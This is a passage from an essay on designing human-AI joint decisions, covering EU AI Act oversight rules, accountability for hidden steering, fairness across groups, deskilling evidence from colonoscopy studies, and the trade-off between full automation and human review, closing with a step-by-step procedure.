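Article 14's wording doesn't require a person to make every decision, except in remote biometric identification, where at least two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A system that automates confident cases could comply if staff can monitor and reverse what it does, although Article 22 might still rule it out. Showing staff exaggerated confidence would be harder to defend, because a person who sees 96% when the true figure is 90% can't interpret the output correctly.

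Oversight rules also assume that adding a person reduces errors. Zana Buçinca, who studies human-AI decisions, argues in AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations* that this assumption can be wrong unless someone designs how the person and the AI interact. In the fact-checking study, people who made every decision with the AI's help were less accurate than the AI alone. Joint optimisation may therefore be most useful where the law requires a person, because the designer can't remove that person to get the AI's higher accuracy.

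### Accountability and hidden steering

The person who signs a decision usually answers for it, but joint optimisation lets a designer shape that decision too. In McLaughlin and Spiess's hiring experiment, the most successful algorithm advised against type E applicants even though three in five of them were good. The design depended on participants overruling this advice for the engineers. If a manager follows such advice and rejects a good applicant, the records will show that the manager made the mistake. But the designer knew that the advice would be wrong for most type E applicants, so the designer should share the responsibility.

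Participants in that experiment could see the algorithm's rule. A useful test of any design is whether it would still work if its users knew how it worked. Grouping scores into three levels passes this test, because people can know about the grouping and still use the levels. Exaggerated confidence would probably stop helping once people learned what the numbers meant.

Disclosure matters more when the designer and the user want different things. The fact-checking study used politically neutral statements, and both researchers and participants wanted correct answers. An insurer could use the same methods to find the display that leads its doctors to approve the fewest claims. Each number it showed might be accurate, but the doctors would be serving a goal they hadn't agreed to.

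### Fairness between groups

Joint optimisation improves average performance, but the gain may not reach everyone. In Mozannar and Sontag's test on tweets, dividing the cases between human and AI widened the gap between dialects in false accusations, so a designer has to measure the final decisions for each group.

The process can be unfair even if accuracy is equal across groups. Suppose an AI is confident about 90% of one group's loan applications but only 60% of another's, perhaps because it was trained on fewer applications from the second group. If the bank automates the decisions the AI is confident about, one applicant in ten from the first group waits for a human decision, compared with four in ten from the second. Some applicants may prefer a human review, but those who need the money that week may not.

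Tailoring the AI's advice to each reviewer could also mean that two identical applicants get different answers because their reviewers saw different displays. In the fact-checking study, separate policies for stronger and weaker participants would have added at most half a point, which is a small gain for treating similar cases differently.

Checking for these gaps requires data on who belongs to which group, and privacy law often restricts such data. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the July amendment extends the legal basis for processing some personal data to detect bias. The change makes the check easier but doesn't settle how large a gap is acceptable.

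### Loss of skill

People who work with an AI may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish colonoscopy centres. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts how Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the colonoscopies before and 22.4% after, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

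In The Hospitalist, the researchers say that detection dropped in several centres and among most of the doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They take this as a sign of a real change in behaviour. In their published conclusion, which the HMP Global Learning Network quotes, they are more careful and say only that exposure to AI "might reduce" detection.

Critics note that the study was not randomised, so the patients in the two periods may have differed. Once the AI was available, doctors may also have used it for some kinds of patient and not others. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

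The Norwegian trial tested the question more directly. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
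| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither inexperienced nor experienced doctors performed significantly better or worse once the AI was removed than before they had it. However, the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period, so the trial provides little evidence about them individually.

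AI might even help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at the work of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. Six doctors are too few to settle the question. Together, the three studies give reason to monitor for loss of skill, but they don't establish that it usually happens.

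A designer can include the risk in the calculation. Suppose detection rises by four percentage points in examinations where a hospital uses AI and falls by six points, as in Poland, in those where it doesn't. Detection then improves overall only if the hospital uses AI in more than 60% of examinations. A hospital that uses it in every examination need only worry about breakdowns and whether its doctors can still tell when the AI is wrong.

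Another option is to make learning part of the goal. Buçinca and her colleagues at Harvard built a system that decides, for each user and case, whether to show a full recommendation, part of an explanation or no answer. It can optimise for immediate accuracy or for the person's learning. In two online experiments, 316 and 964 people chose exercise programmes for fictional patients. The version optimised for accuracy led to significantly better decisions than always showing a recommendation with an explanation. An organisation that wants skilled staff in five years might accept slightly worse decisions now and choose the version optimised for learning.

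### The case for full automation

Agarwal and colleagues project that if 1,000 statements needed checking, Sol with web search would get 864 right on its own. If people made every decision with its help, they would get 830 right, 34 fewer than Sol alone, and spend about 12 hours on it. The best mix of the two approaches would get 867 right and take people 1.7 hours.

Automation also avoids most of the difficulties of joint design. Fatigue and coaching from colleagues don't change the AI's answers. Designers don't have to estimate how users will respond to the AI's advice, and they don't risk steering users without their knowledge. They can also test the AI on thousands of past cases in an afternoon.

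Improvements in AI also favour automation. Amin and colleagues' theory implies that if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better, the AI alone will eventually do best wherever the two share evidence. Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap" in seven clinical studies, in which a much stronger AI can discourage people from correcting it. A person who rarely intervenes adds cost and delay, and may give everyone else a false sense of safety.

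### The case for keeping people in charge

All of those figures come from cases that have known answers and resemble future cases. Automation is most dangerous when new cases differ from the tested ones, because one system then makes the same mistake everywhere and nobody is looking at the cases. A person who catches one broken-leg case a year, where a rare fact the model doesn't consider should change the decision, will hardly affect a test on past data but may prevent that year's worst error.

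The AI doesn't always perform better than the human. In the Dane County bail trial, the risk-assessment tool alone tended to make worse decisions than the judge, and so did a large language model. In Germany, radiologists found 20 cancers among the mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal.

Accuracy also leaves out things people value in a decision. A defendant can give a judge an argument that no database contains, and can appeal to someone who has to give reasons. Keeping people in practice lets an organisation return to human decisions if the AI fails or its supplier withdraws it. An organisation that automates everything may, after a few years, have nobody left who can check or replace the system.

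The argument for joint optimisation depends on people having the time, knowledge and authority to overrule the AI. The clerk with 20 seconds per file lacks the time to provide the benefits of human review. For checking large numbers of low-stakes claims, the figures support automation, with a few cases sent to people. For bail, where outcomes are partly hidden and the judge did better than the tool, they support leaving the decision to the judge.

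### A decision procedure

1. Find out whether the AI may decide any cases alone, under the law and the organisation's own rules.
2. Set the cost of a false negative, a false positive and an hour of human time. If nobody can score the outcome, even roughly, don't optimise for it.
3. Compare the person alone, the AI alone and the person with the AI on similar cases, and break the results down by the AI's assessment.
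4. If automation is allowed, delegate only the cases where people reduce errors by enough to justify their time. If there are none, automate everything and choose the model for its performance alone.
5. If a person must decide, find out whether they know anything the AI doesn't. If they do, show them the AI's assessment and help them combine it with their own evidence. If they don't, test a simpler recommendation that is easier to follow.
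6. Retrain the model for the joint result only if changing the display and the split of cases leaves a large gap, and people's responses are stable enough to train on.
7. Test the complete design on the people who will use it. Check the final decisions for each group, and tell users how the advice works.
8. Keep sending people a random sample of automated cases, and have them do some work without the AI. Measure again whenever the model, the staff or the mix of cases changes.
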